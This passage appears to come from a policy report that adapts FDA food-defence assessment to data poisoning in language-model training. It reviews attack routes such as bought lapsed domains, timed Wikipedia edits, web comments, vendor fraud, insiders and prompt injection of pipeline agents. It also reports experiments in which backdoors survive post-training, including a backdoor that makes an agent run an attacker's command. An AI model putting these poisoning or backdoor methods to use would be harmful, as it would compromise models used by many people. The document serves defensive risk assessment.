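None of these audits shows that propaganda changed a model during training. Chatbots can search the web while answering, so a link to a Pravda page is evidence that the search found the page. That could happen even if the developer had removed every Pravda article from the pretraining corpus. To separate the effects of training from those of search, researchers would have to test models with search turned off, or train one model with the articles and another without them. Graf and colleagues' experiments with planted text are closer to the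 second design. They are stronger evidence that the method could work than the audits are that Russia has succeeded with it.

Ordinary quality control can filter out much of the Pravda material. The network's addresses are public, so a developer can blacklist them, and deduplication removes many of the reprints. These methods would do less against the same claims rewritten by a language model and posted as comments on respectable sites.

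Companies have a similar interest in what models recommend. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) made a model more likely to recommend a fictitious coffee machine by adding a specially constructed string of text to the machine's page. The model read that page while answering, so this manipulated search results rather than training data. A seller who wanted to influence training could plant favourable text across the web, as Graf and colleagues did for aircraft makers.

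Like food fraudsters, sellers want the benefit to continue. Search engine companies have fought them for decades, and that long record helps show which subjects attract them, so FDA's argument for treating fraud as a foreseeable hazard applies well here. The harm is also usually modest, although a campaign promoting a useless cancer treatment could do as much damage as sabotage.

### Activists, artists and vendors

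Some website owners publish corrupting text because they object to AI companies taking their work, or to AI itself. Nepenthes, a program released in early 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of linked pages filled with gibberish. Heuristic filters and quality classifiers should remove nearly all of that. Poison Fountain, which The Register reported on in January 2026, is more ambitious. Its organisers ask website owners to pass crawlers text that includes program code with subtle errors. They say openly that they want to damage AI systems.

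Most of these acts are aimed at developers, so FDA's approach would leave them out. FDA excluded vandalism by people with grudges because they attack at convenient points, where they can usually do little harm. That reason does not hold for pretraining data. Publishing web pages is convenient, and a few hundred pages may be enough to affect a model that millions of people use. Code that looks correct but contains a security flaw could harm those users even if the person who published it was only angry at the developer.

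Artists' tools are a milder case, and so far they mainly target models that generate images. Glaze makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it will not learn the artist's style. Nightshade goes further and teaches the model false associations, for example between the word "dog" and pictures of cats. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), who developed Nightshade, found that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a leading image model's response to a chosen prompt. They say they want to make unlicensed training more expensive, so that developers pay for pictures instead.

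A developer can avoid most of this by licensing images or leaving out those whose owners object. It may still need to check for altered images, since copies circulate without their original notices. Covering the tools in an assessment would not make them illegal or imply that the artists had done anything wrong. Part 121 likewise puts duties on food companies, while other laws deal with people who tamper with food.

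Vendors who pass off cheap data as something better are committing fraud of the kind Part 117 covers. The risk is greatest in post-training, for which developers buy many human-written examples and ratings. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of the crowd workers they paid to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. The study covered only 44 workers, and some may have seen nothing wrong with using a model. Still, a vendor that pays by the item gives its workers a strong reason to use one, and may have little reason to check.

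Austrofood's mistakes suggest that a certificate of human authorship proves little if nobody tests the data, and that a clean record may only mean nobody has looked. Developers can audit how a vendor collects its data, compare samples with known machine-made text, and pay a second person to redo a few tasks. These checks belong in ordinary purchasing and quality control. But a vendor's staff can also plant a backdoor in the same files, so the separate assessment should cover the vendor's access even if fraud checks remain part of purchasing and quality control.

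### Setting the scope without reading minds

Reviewers often cannot establish intent, which is the obvious objection to sorting acts this way. A page praising Airbus over Boeing might come from an aviation enthusiast, a marketing agency or someone running a poisoning campaign. If developers had to establish the author's purpose before deciding which programme applied, they would rarely be able to apply any.

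Part 121 offers a way around this. A facility never has to identify anyone who intends to cause wide-scale harm, even though the definition of food defence in eCFR depends on that intent. At each step, the facility assesses only the potential impact of contamination, an attacker's access and the attacker's ability to succeed. Any countermeasure it adopts will therefore work against both terrorists and disgruntled employees.

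A developer could likewise set the scope of its assessment by capability and consequence, covering any step at which a person with realistic means could seriously harm many people through the trained model. Realistic means might include publishing several hundred web pages, buying an expired domain that crawlers still visit, or having permission to edit stored data. This scope would include Poison Fountain's faulty code and probably exclude Nepenthes' gibberish, though both come from activists. It would also exclude most product promotion, but not promotion of a dangerous medicine.

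The definition of serious harm therefore matters a great deal. The FDA could use illness and death, and it dropped economic disruption from its definition of food defence between the proposal and the final rule. Whether political persuasion should count for AI is much more contentious. If it does, a regulator could order developers to keep out propaganda, which would give it some influence over which political views models learn. A narrower duty could cover coordinated deception, such as thousands of fake commenters posing as independent people, but not openly published opinion.

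Sabotage can't be distinguished from accidents by its consequences either, since an honest mistake about a drug dose could also kill someone. The separate assessment differs from ordinary quality control because it assumes an attacker who adapts. Knowing the motive helps mainly after a developer has found contamination. A seller will probably keep posting for as long as it is profitable, so the developer can watch for similar posts, but a saboteur may already have planted everything the attack needs.

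## Mapping the supply chain and who can reach it

To assess what an attacker could do, a developer first needs a map of the places where someone could add text to the training data. Food companies start from a flow diagram of the plant, from the delivery bay to the loading dock. A developer's map has to start before the data reaches the company, because strangers write most of the text and other organisations often collect it.

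### Drawing the process map

FDA's 2019 draft guidance recommends that, to prepare, a company assemble a team from different parts of the plant, describe the product, draw a flow diagram and write a short description of each step in the diagram. The company leaves out anything that never touches the food, such as mail handling. It can also group similar products, so strawberry and raspberry yogurt may share a diagram if they go through the same steps.

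FDA's sample description covers a small tank that regulates the flow of raw juice into a pasteuriser. The tank usually contains 130–150 gallons, and the juice stays in it for about 8–10 minutes. The tank has a lid on top, but workers don't generally open it during production. They clean the tank once a week. From these facts, an assessor can estimate how many servings a person could contaminate there and work out how that person would get to the juice.

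A developer could describe a corpus waiting for training in the same way. The entry might record (the figures here are invented) that ten trillion tokens sit in cloud storage for three weeks, that 14 engineers and two automated programs can change the files, and that nobody checks the text again before training starts.

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, provide a skeleton for the rest of the map. They divide data work into three parts:

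- ingestion, which brings in material from outside sources;
- dataset construction, in which people or programs label, clean and filter that material;
- the pipelines around a finished model, which supply it with documents and record what users ask and how it answers.

Some of those records go back into training, so any chatbot user may be supplying training text.

They also put the pipeline's software and settings on the map. Changing a rule that routes incoming data, or the number of times a program retries a failed download, can change the corpus even if nobody touches the sources or the training code. Much of the software comes from outside too. Cesarano and Monperrus traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that AI systems commonly use and found 11,508 packages with about 392 million lines of code. That total covers software for running models as well as preparing data, so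 a data pipeline alone would depend on less. Even so, few developers could say who can publish an update to each package they use.

When the FDA published its food defence rule in 2016, it explained that a facility should list every step before judging any of them, since each has some vulnerability. A map of the training data supply chain made the same way would include downloading, copying and storage, even though none of these steps is supposed to change the text.

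### Judging access

In a data pipeline, the equivalent of physical access to food is the ability to add or change text, or change the rules for which text to keep.

FDA generally wants facilities to judge access as if their existing locks were absent. Suppose workers routinely lock the lid of a mixing tank. If the tank would be significantly vulnerable without the lock, it becomes an actionable process step and the lock becomes its mitigation strategy, so the facility has to check that workers use the lock. If the assessor had counted the lock, the tank would not have become an actionable process step and the facility would not have had to make that check.

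A different tank might be part of a sealed system that nobody could open without visibly disrupting production. FDA calls this an inherent characteristic, meaning a feature the step needs to operate properly, and allows the assessor to take it into account.

Most protections in a data pipeline are locks in this sense. An administrator can change a storage permission in seconds, and the pipeline runs just as well afterwards. A few limits are inherent. Nobody can publish a page today and get it into a crawl that finished in 2019, although someone with access to the stored crawl could still alter it. A filter that only deletes text cannot add any, so someone who controls it can let poison through but has to insert the poison elsewhere in the pipeline. Someone who controls a program that rewrites text can insert the poison there.

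The draft guidance includes an optional scale for rating access. A step scores 10 if an inside attacker can touch the product directly, 8 if they have to open something but need no tools, 5 if they have partial access, 3 if they would struggle without special equipment, and 1 if they cannot reach it at all. A web page with an open comment form would score 10 for almost anyone.

### The entry points

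| Entry point | Who can put text there | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | Site owners, and anyone who can comment on a site | Crawlers may skip the page and filters may delete it |
| Wiki snapshots | Anyone who can edit an article | Other editors undo bad edits, often within minutes |
| Lapsed domains in published link lists | Anyone who buys the domain | Only people who download the material afterwards receive the new content |
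| Code repositories | Anyone who starts a project, and contributors whose changes a maintainer accepts | Maintainers review changes, and developers filter the code |
| Dataset hosts | The publisher of a dataset, anyone who takes over the publisher's account, and the host's staff | Users may notice a change if they compare copies |
| Licensed and vendor data | The supplier's staff and freelancers, and the supplier's own sources | Contracts and spot checks |
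| Text written by other models | Anyone who influenced the other model or wrote the text it worked from | Rewriting destroys some planted text |
| The developer's own systems | Staff, contractors and software agents who can change data, filters or settings | Permissions, and review by colleagues |

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, sort attackers by what they can reach. The categories include people who can influence a corpus, people who can tamper with software or model files, and insiders with privileged access to stored data. Natanzi and Tang stress that the categories overlap, since an attacker may start with public access and use it to gain more.

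Code repositories are about as open as the web. Anyone can put anything in a new project, but a maintainer must approve changes to an established one. Reflection's preference for code from popular projects gives only slight protection, because it applies only when several projects contain the same file and so doesn't filter out a harmful file that appears in just one.

Dataset hosts give a single person unusual reach because many developers download the same files. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers disclosed in February 2024 that about 100 models on the main public model-sharing site carried code that attacked any computer that loaded them. The case involved models rather than datasets, but it shows that uploaded files may get little checking before other people download them. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material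 in LAION-5B, a list of five billion images with captions, and nobody could name all the image generators that developers had built with it.

With licensed and vendor data, the developer knows the supplier but often not the people who wrote or handled each item. Suppliers can also change how they clean their data without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that such a change enters the customer's dataset unnoticed unless the customer records the state of the source at the time.

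Text generated by another model can contain poison that the model learned or poison from the page it was rewriting. Graf and colleagues tested the second case by planting text in web pages and having a language model paraphrase each page one paragraph at a time. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65% of the documents. Trigger words in a test of harmful answers survived in about 7%, and strings of random characters in only about 1%. Rewriting therefore hinders crude backdoors much more than it hinders propaganda.

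### Lapsed domains and wiki snapshots

By the early 2020s, researchers had written hundreds of papers on what poisoned data could do to a model, most of which assumed that the attacker could change the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, were the first to show in practice how an outsider could make such changes.

The publisher of a large image collection often distributes only captions and web addresses, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, and each user downloads the images separately. The publisher may have checked the images, but the user receives whatever is at those addresses on the day of the download. Some of the domains will have lapsed by then, and anyone can buy a lapsed domain and put new images at the old addresses.

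Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. LAION-400M is an earlier, smaller list from the publisher of LAION-5B. COYO-700M, another image list, was vulnerable from the day it was released. Its publisher had taken nearly a year to compile it, and by then 0.1% of the images were on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

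To find out whether people still downloaded such lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They answered requests with an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. They used strict criteria to exclude ordinary crawlers, and in six months counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

They also checked whether someone had already done this by searching two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only match was a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements. This is mildly reassuring about those two image collections as they stood in 2022, but it provides very little evidence about text.

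Their other route was Wikipedia. Its rules forbid crawling the live site, so developers use the official snapshots, which appear on a published schedule. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is online when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. From the timing of past snapshots and 18 months of edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. The proportion was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they studied, and it reached 25% in one.

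The researchers estimated these figures from records and did not edit Wikipedia themselves. They acknowledge that Wikipedia would block an attacker long before the attacker had changed one article in 15. But an attacker interested in a few hundred articles would not need to change that many.

Several publishers have since responded. Six of the ten datasets now come with a fingerprint of each image, so that a user's software can reject any image that has changed, and the most popular download program can check these fingerprints. Two older datasets already had fingerprints, but most programs for downloading those datasets didn't check them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no fingerprints. The researchers also told Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, about the snapshot problem, and its staff acknowledged it.

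Fingerprints don't help with an open crawl such as Common Crawl, because there is no trusted earlier copy to compare with. A page may change completely between visits for legitimate reasons, and nobody is responsible for reviewing the changes. Someone who buys a lapsed domain before the next crawl is simply the new owner of a site that the crawler already visits.

### How many comments reach a corpus

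Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues, who therefore studied the rest of the web. They wanted to know how likely it is that a comment on an ordinary page ends up in the finished corpus. They call this the probability of inclusion and break it into three parts:

P(inclusion) = P(the page accepts comments) × P(the comment survives text extraction) × P(the page survives filtering)

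Each of the last two probabilities applies only to what has passed the stage before.

For the first part, they examined 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with test texts averaging about 37 words, and ran the pages through the published Dolma 3 process. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Applied to a million crawled pages, these rates give the following figures.

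| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes heuristic filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes English filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

Deduplication made no difference. About 0.13% of attempted pages therefore reach the corpus (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the stage rates support the lower figure. In experiments, 250 documents have been enough for a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

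Most of those attempts would fail immediately, because the figure includes the 96.6% of pages that have no comment section. An attacker who skipped these pages would have to post about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)). But many comment sections require an account. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that about 23% of pages with comments accepted posts without one. If those pages pass filtering at the same rate as the others, an attacker unwilling to register would have to go through some 820,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments. The 23% is only a rough guide, because the separate count cannot describe the same set of pages as the main sample. It lists 372,883 pages with comments, more than twice the total number of pages in the main sample.

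The filters removed most of the planted comments, but there is little sign that they detected them. Pages with planted comments survived filtering 5.5% of the time, not much less than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The filters score whole pages, so a comment's survival depends largely on the article above it. This is probably also why the survival rate did not rise significantly when the researchers had a language model redraft the planted text over several rounds, using feedback on which versions had survived. Testing drafts against a filter seems to help much less when the attacker controls only one paragraph of someone else's page.

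### Why advertisements failed

Advertisers pay to put their words on other people's pages, but those words seem unlikely to reach training data through Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty. An advertising network usually chooses the advertisement when a visitor's browser runs the code on the page, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

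Some crawlers do run the code, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser. Most of the slots now filled, but three-quarters of them displayed their contents in a separate frame, which keeps the words out of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all automatic topic suggestions and stray program code, not anything advertisers had written.

The study covered only advertisements that networks place automatically. It left out sponsored articles and other material that a site's owner approves, which may well be part of the page's text. The result is still useful for mapping the supply chain, because it shows that a route that looks wide open to a human reader was in fact closed, and an assessor who scored it by looking at the page would have been wrong.

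### What the simulation leaves out

To avoid harming anyone, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they could not measure how many comments a spam filter or moderator would remove. Their sample also consists of pages that Common Crawl had already saved, whereas an attacker has to guess which pages it will visit next, and the comment must still be there when it does. Both limitations make the 0.13% figure too high.

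Other differences could raise or lower the estimate. A developer's private crawler may visit other sites or return more often, and its filters may be stricter or looser than those of Dolma 3. Some developers may remove comments altogether, while others repeat highly rated pages, along with any comments on them. The figure of 190,000 attempts is also based on counting a short comment as equal to a whole poisoned document, which probably makes the attack look easier than it is.

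The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude for one public pipeline. If the true probability were ten times lower, an attacker would need about 1.9 million attempts, which is a lot of work but perhaps feasible for a state with automated accounts. Outsiders cannot narrow the range for a private pipeline, but its developer could, simply by adding harmless test comments to its own copy of a crawl, isolated from real training data, and counting how many remained after processing.

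### Insiders in food plants and in data work

Most people who can reach the food in a plant work there or visit on business, and FDA calls the inside attacker "the highest risk" in its draft guidance. The agency mentions a foiled plot in the United Kingdom in which a food factory employee had been investigating poisons to put in supermarket food. It tells assessors to assume that an inside attacker understands the plant's basic operations and can obtain a lethal contaminant that nobody would notice in the food. It also tells them to consider drivers, temporary workers and pest control contractors as well as permanent staff.

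FDA also had a practical reason to concentrate on insiders. An outsider who reaches the food has already got past the fences and badge checks, so a tank that is protected from employees is also protected from intruders.

This reasoning depends on outsiders having to break in. But the developer's crawler, or Common Crawl's, fetches text from the open web, so outsiders can add material without breaking in. A developer could vet every employee and lock every storage system and still not stop a planted comment. It has to assess outsiders at each point where it takes in material, and insiders at every step from there to training.

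Access is also a poor way to compare web sources. In a food plant, an enclosed pipe scores lower for access than an open mixing bowl, which helps the company decide where to spend its money. Almost every kind of web source would get the top score, because somebody unknown to the developer can write to it. Web sources differ much more in how much planted text gets through, so an estimate of this, like that of Graf and colleagues, is more informative than an access score.

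An employee who can edit the corpus after the last filter has a nearly 100% chance of getting each document included, and so would need to add only about 250 documents, while an outsider would need 190,000 attempts. But few employees have this access, they may leave a record of what they changed, and they risk their jobs and prosecution. An outsider can stay anonymous and try again with every new crawl.

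FDA could cite real attacks and plots by food workers. The evidence on insiders in data work is much thinner. Natanzi and Tang include insiders with access to stored data among their attackers, but the typical attacks they list for these insiders are stealing data, making unsafe policy changes, abusing logs and blocking rollback to an earlier version. They don't list poisoning, and they give no figures for how often insiders carry out any of these attacks. There is no good basis yet for ranking insiders above outsiders, as FDA did, or below them.

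Outsiders can also gain an insider's access. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in early 2026 attackers published a tampered release of a popular AI software package that stole credentials for cloud services. Someone with the right credentials can edit a stored corpus just as an employee can.

Software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, create a similar problem. An agent that maintains a data pipeline has the permissions its operators gave it, and it may read web pages, code and documentation as it works. Someone can hide instructions in that material, hoping the model will follow them, which is called indirect prompt injection. An outsider with no account at the company might use this technique to get an agent to loosen a filter or add a source. The map should therefore list each agent alongside the staff, with its permissions and the outside material it reads.

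## Judging whether poison would take hold and what harm it could do

An attacker who gets text into a corpus succeeds only if the model learns the intended behaviour from it and keeps that behaviour through post-training. Under the food rule, an assessor would consider this as part of the attacker's ability to succeed, and would judge the consequences separately, as the impact. Food assessors can look up how much of a substance makes a person ill, but AI assessors have only a few experiments in which researchers poisoned training data and trained models on it.

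### A share of the data or a number of documents

Pretraining is expensive, so early studies of language models mostly poisoned the smaller datasets that developers use in post-training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through post-training. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The researchers then used clean data to train the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

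The researchers tried four behaviours, each in its own set of models. Three were backdoors. When the trigger appeared, the model was supposed to produce gibberish, repeat confidential text from its instructions, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth was a preference for one product over another, or for a false statement over a true one. It had no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject.

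Three of the four attacks survived post-training. Some models produced gibberish every time the trigger appeared, the larger poisoned models leaked more confidential text than clean models did under a handwritten attack, and the planted preferences were still measurable. The backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests failed, apparently because safety training overwrote it, although its trigger still often made the answers incoherent. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, and survived even when poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens.

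Even 0.001% of the training data can be a lot of text. For a model trained on as much data as Reflection's Beam, it would be 238 million tokens. If attackers always needed a fixed share of the data, poisoning would become harder as corpora grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that larger models do not need more poisoned documents to learn a backdoor that makes them produce gibberish. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, gave the larger ones proportionally more clean data, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

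The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this had no noticeable effect on the backdoor, probably because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

The same team found much the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. For a model of 8 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

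success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

where n is the total number of examples and p is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, if the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to get the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit their results too.

Graf and colleagues used the figure of 250 documents to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to try, but that number comes from models that had not been through post-training. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The backdoor almost stopped working after they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. This was a harsh test, though, because the examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour,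 and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to counter it.

### A backdoor in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through a full course of post-training. The behaviour was to run a program supplied by the attacker, who could change what the program did long after the model's release. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% poison. They then used clean data and the same three stages of post-training as Olmo 3 to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

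The paper reports that the attack worked on about 92% of requests to the largest model. The researchers gave the agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, let it answer each one 32 times, and counted a request as a success if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. They also reported the share of all answers that contained the command. They tested two triggers, one that could appear in a user's own request and one that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

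| Parameters | Trigger in the user's request: at least 1 of 32 answers | Trigger in the user's request: all answers | Trigger placed by the attacker: at least 1 of 32 answers | Trigger placed by the attacker: all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers argue that one success in 32 is the right test because an agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable when the attacker is trying to break into a particular company. To estimate how many users would be harmed, an assessor should use the success rate across all answers.

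The two rates also show that the backdoor worked more often on some requests than on others. If every request had a 1.8% chance of producing the command on each try, 44% of requests would produce it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of requests. A short test could easily miss those requests even if the tester knew the trigger.

Results also varied widely between training runs. The researchers trained each model three times, and the middle-sized model's 51.9% is an average of runs that ranged from 24% to 84%. The way they wrote the poison mattered even more. The largest model reached 92.7% with the first style but only 3.2% with a second. An assessor who tested only the weaker style would conclude that the model was nearly safe.

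Clean models never produced the command. The poisoned ones produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to similar requests without the trigger, and did as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability. Testing before post-training would also have been misleading. At that stage, the attack's success rate on the largest model averaged 30% and was only 1.3% in one run, but it rose to 92% after the first stage of post-training. The researchers think the model first had to learn the format in which an agent receives requests.

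But this attack needed far more poison than the gibberish did. The full amount of poison was about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the data. With 2,500 documents and the trigger that an attacker has to place, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% in a matching run with the full amount. With 250 documents, none of the agents from five runs covering all three model sizes ever produced the command.

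Those 250 documents were much shorter than the ones Souly and colleagues used, and contained only about 50,000 tokens. But 2,500 such documents, which contained slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250, also had very little effect. Each of these smaller tests was run only once, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, we cannot assume that 250 documents is the amount needed for every backdoor.

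### A preference that fades

Training experiments by Graf and colleagues suggest the opposite about model size. They trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data containing planted text that favoured one company over a rival. They tested three pairs of companies and varied the poison from 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens. They then trained the models to imitate clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

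To measure the preference, the researchers took statements favouring the promoted company, swapped the two companies' names, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model favoured the promoted company 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Post-training reduced this difference to 7.4 points, and reduced the largest model's from 19.0 points to 2.6. When the planted text contained no labels marking it as a conversation, the largest model kept none of the preference.

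The effect before post-training seems to have depended more on the amount of poison than on its share of the data. Larger models trained on more text, so the same share gave them more poison. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and the 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% both received roughly 270,000 tokens of poison, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Other pairs match less closely, but the pattern resembles the one Souly and colleagues found for gibberish.

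The differences after post-training are harder to interpret because the researchers tested each pair of companies on only 20 statements that they had kept out of training. A shift of two or three points could easily be chance. The results are good evidence that most of the preference disappeared in the larger models, but they cannot show whether a little of it remained.

### Why the experiments disagree

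The studies disagree most obviously about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep a planted command, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more confidential text, but they saw no clear pattern for the other behaviours. The model sizes in the first two studies overlap only slightly, because the largest model Graf and colleagues tested was smaller than the middle one Hu and colleagues tested.

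The trend in the agent study is also less regular than it looks. In single runs with 50,000 documents and the trigger that an attacker has to place, the success rates over 32 tries were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. The larger models had more clean data in these runs, so dilution may have affected the results. The middle model's high rate may also be due to chance.

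Differences in the planted behaviour probably explain part of the disagreement. Post-training seems best at removing a behaviour when it teaches the model to do something incompatible with it. Safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, removed the backdoor that made them comply. Training models to answer German questions in English removed the switch to German. Clean examples of computer commands, by contrast, don't directly contradict what a model learned to do when the trigger appears.

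A trigger may protect a planted behaviour from post-training, because clean post-training data doesn't contain the trigger. A planted preference between two companies lacks this protection, because any training that changes how a model answers ordinary questions could also change the preference. This can't be the whole explanation, because planted preferences survived post-training in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Those models were mostly larger and went through different post-training, and nobody has established which difference was responsible.

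The measures differ as well. Comparing the likelihood of two statements can reveal a slight preference that would rarely change a model's written answer. Counting commands misses slight tendencies, and counting an attack as successful if one of 32 attempts works makes an occasional behaviour look frequent. A 2.6-point shift in preference and a 92.7% success rate are on different scales, so an assessor shouldn't use them to rank the two attacks.

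Whether count or share matters also depends on the attacker's aim. Someone might want to make a model worse at everything, without planting any particular behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corrupted data and measured how much harder the models found it to predict clean text. The increase in perplexity, relative to a clean model, roughly followed

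damage = C × s^a

where s is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are numbers that depend on the model and how long it has trained. In a simple theory, a would be 2, so cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured values weren't whole numbers. The researchers suggest that rare examples contain much of the useful information in the data, so a model that learns more from those examples also learns more from rare poison. They proved this for a simplified model and offer it only as a hypothesis for language models.

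Damage of this kind is mainly a matter for ordinary quality control. If an attacker managed to corrupt a large enough share of the data to cause it, the developer would see worse results on the tests it already runs.

### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Beam trained on about 90 times as many tokens. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success was still rising at 4 billion parameters, but say they lacked the computing power to confirm this. Three model sizes are a weak basis for predicting what happens in models hundreds of times larger.

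Developers of frontier models may also do much more post-training than the agent study included. Its reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, each answered with a single command. Longer training on varied tasks might weaken the backdoor or leave it intact, as the study's three stages mostly did. None of the models went through midtraining, which could dilute the poison with better data or, if a poisoned page scored highly, repeat it.

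The planted behaviours were also simple. The command was a fixed piece of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether poison could teach an agent to hide a different security flaw in each program it writes. Such behaviour would be more difficult to learn, but users would also find it much harder to notice.

All these teams put poison straight into the training data, whereas an attacker on the open web would first have to get it past the crawler and filters. The attacker's poison would often be shorter, too. The comments that Graf and colleagues used to estimate the inclusion probability averaged about 37 words, while the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the effect depends on the total amount of text, it would take more than 8,000 such comments to replace the 250 documents, but 250 comments might be enough if it depends on the number of separate examples.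 The experiments do not show which is right.

The experiments also leave out some advantages attackers have, such as testing poison on small models first and trying again with each new crawl.

A developer could answer some of these questions for its own models. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors in large training runs, in different amounts, and checking which ones survive. This would measure the effect of the developer's actual post-training, but only on the kinds of behaviour someone thought to plant.

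### The attacker's ability to succeed

Food assessors also have to judge attacks that nobody has carried out. In its draft guidance, FDA tells them to consider how much contaminant an attacker would need, whether the attacker could add it unnoticed, and whether a later step would dilute, concentrate or remove it.

For training data, the amount of poison needed to cause a given behaviour is the number and length of the poisoned documents. Adding clean data dilutes the poison, though the gibberish experiments suggest that this may not help. Repeating highly rated pages concentrates any poison in them. Post-training may remove poison, much as washing or cooking may remove a contaminant from food. The FDA warns companies against assessing only contaminants that their process would neutralise, since an attacker could choose one that survives. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't dismiss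 a vulnerability just because safety training removes one kind of backdoor.

In food, the amount of contaminant an attacker needs also grows with the number of people they want to harm. In one FDA example, a 50,000-gallon tank holds 800,000 one-cup servings. The agency suggests assuming a dose of 40 milligrams per serving, so an attacker would have to bring 32 kilograms of contaminant to the tank. The number of documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor does not depend on how many people use the model.

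The 40 milligrams is the dose of what FDA calls a representative contaminant, an imaginary substance based on the properties of several real ones. FDA uses it because assessing every possible poison at every step takes too long, and because the results for a real poison would be more useful to an attacker. AI assessors could similarly agree on a representative attack, with a fixed number of documents and a fixed chance of surviving post-training.

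The results would depend heavily on how many poisoned documents an attack is assumed to need. If 250 are enough, both outsiders and insiders are a serious concern. If a harmful command takes 500,000, an outsider posting comments would have to try about 385 million pages, given the estimated 0.13% chance of inclusion, but an insider who can edit the stored corpus could still add all the documents in one upload. A developer could assess each step with both numbers and record which steps are vulnerable only under the lower one.

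The lower number is cautious, because no experiment has shown that 250 documents can plant a harmful command that survives post-training. But the food rule requires only a reasonable expectation of wide-scale harm, not proof that an attack would work. Under a similar standard, a developer could treat the lower number as possible for simple behaviours and would need better evidence before ruling it out for complex ones.

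### What to count instead of illnesses and servings

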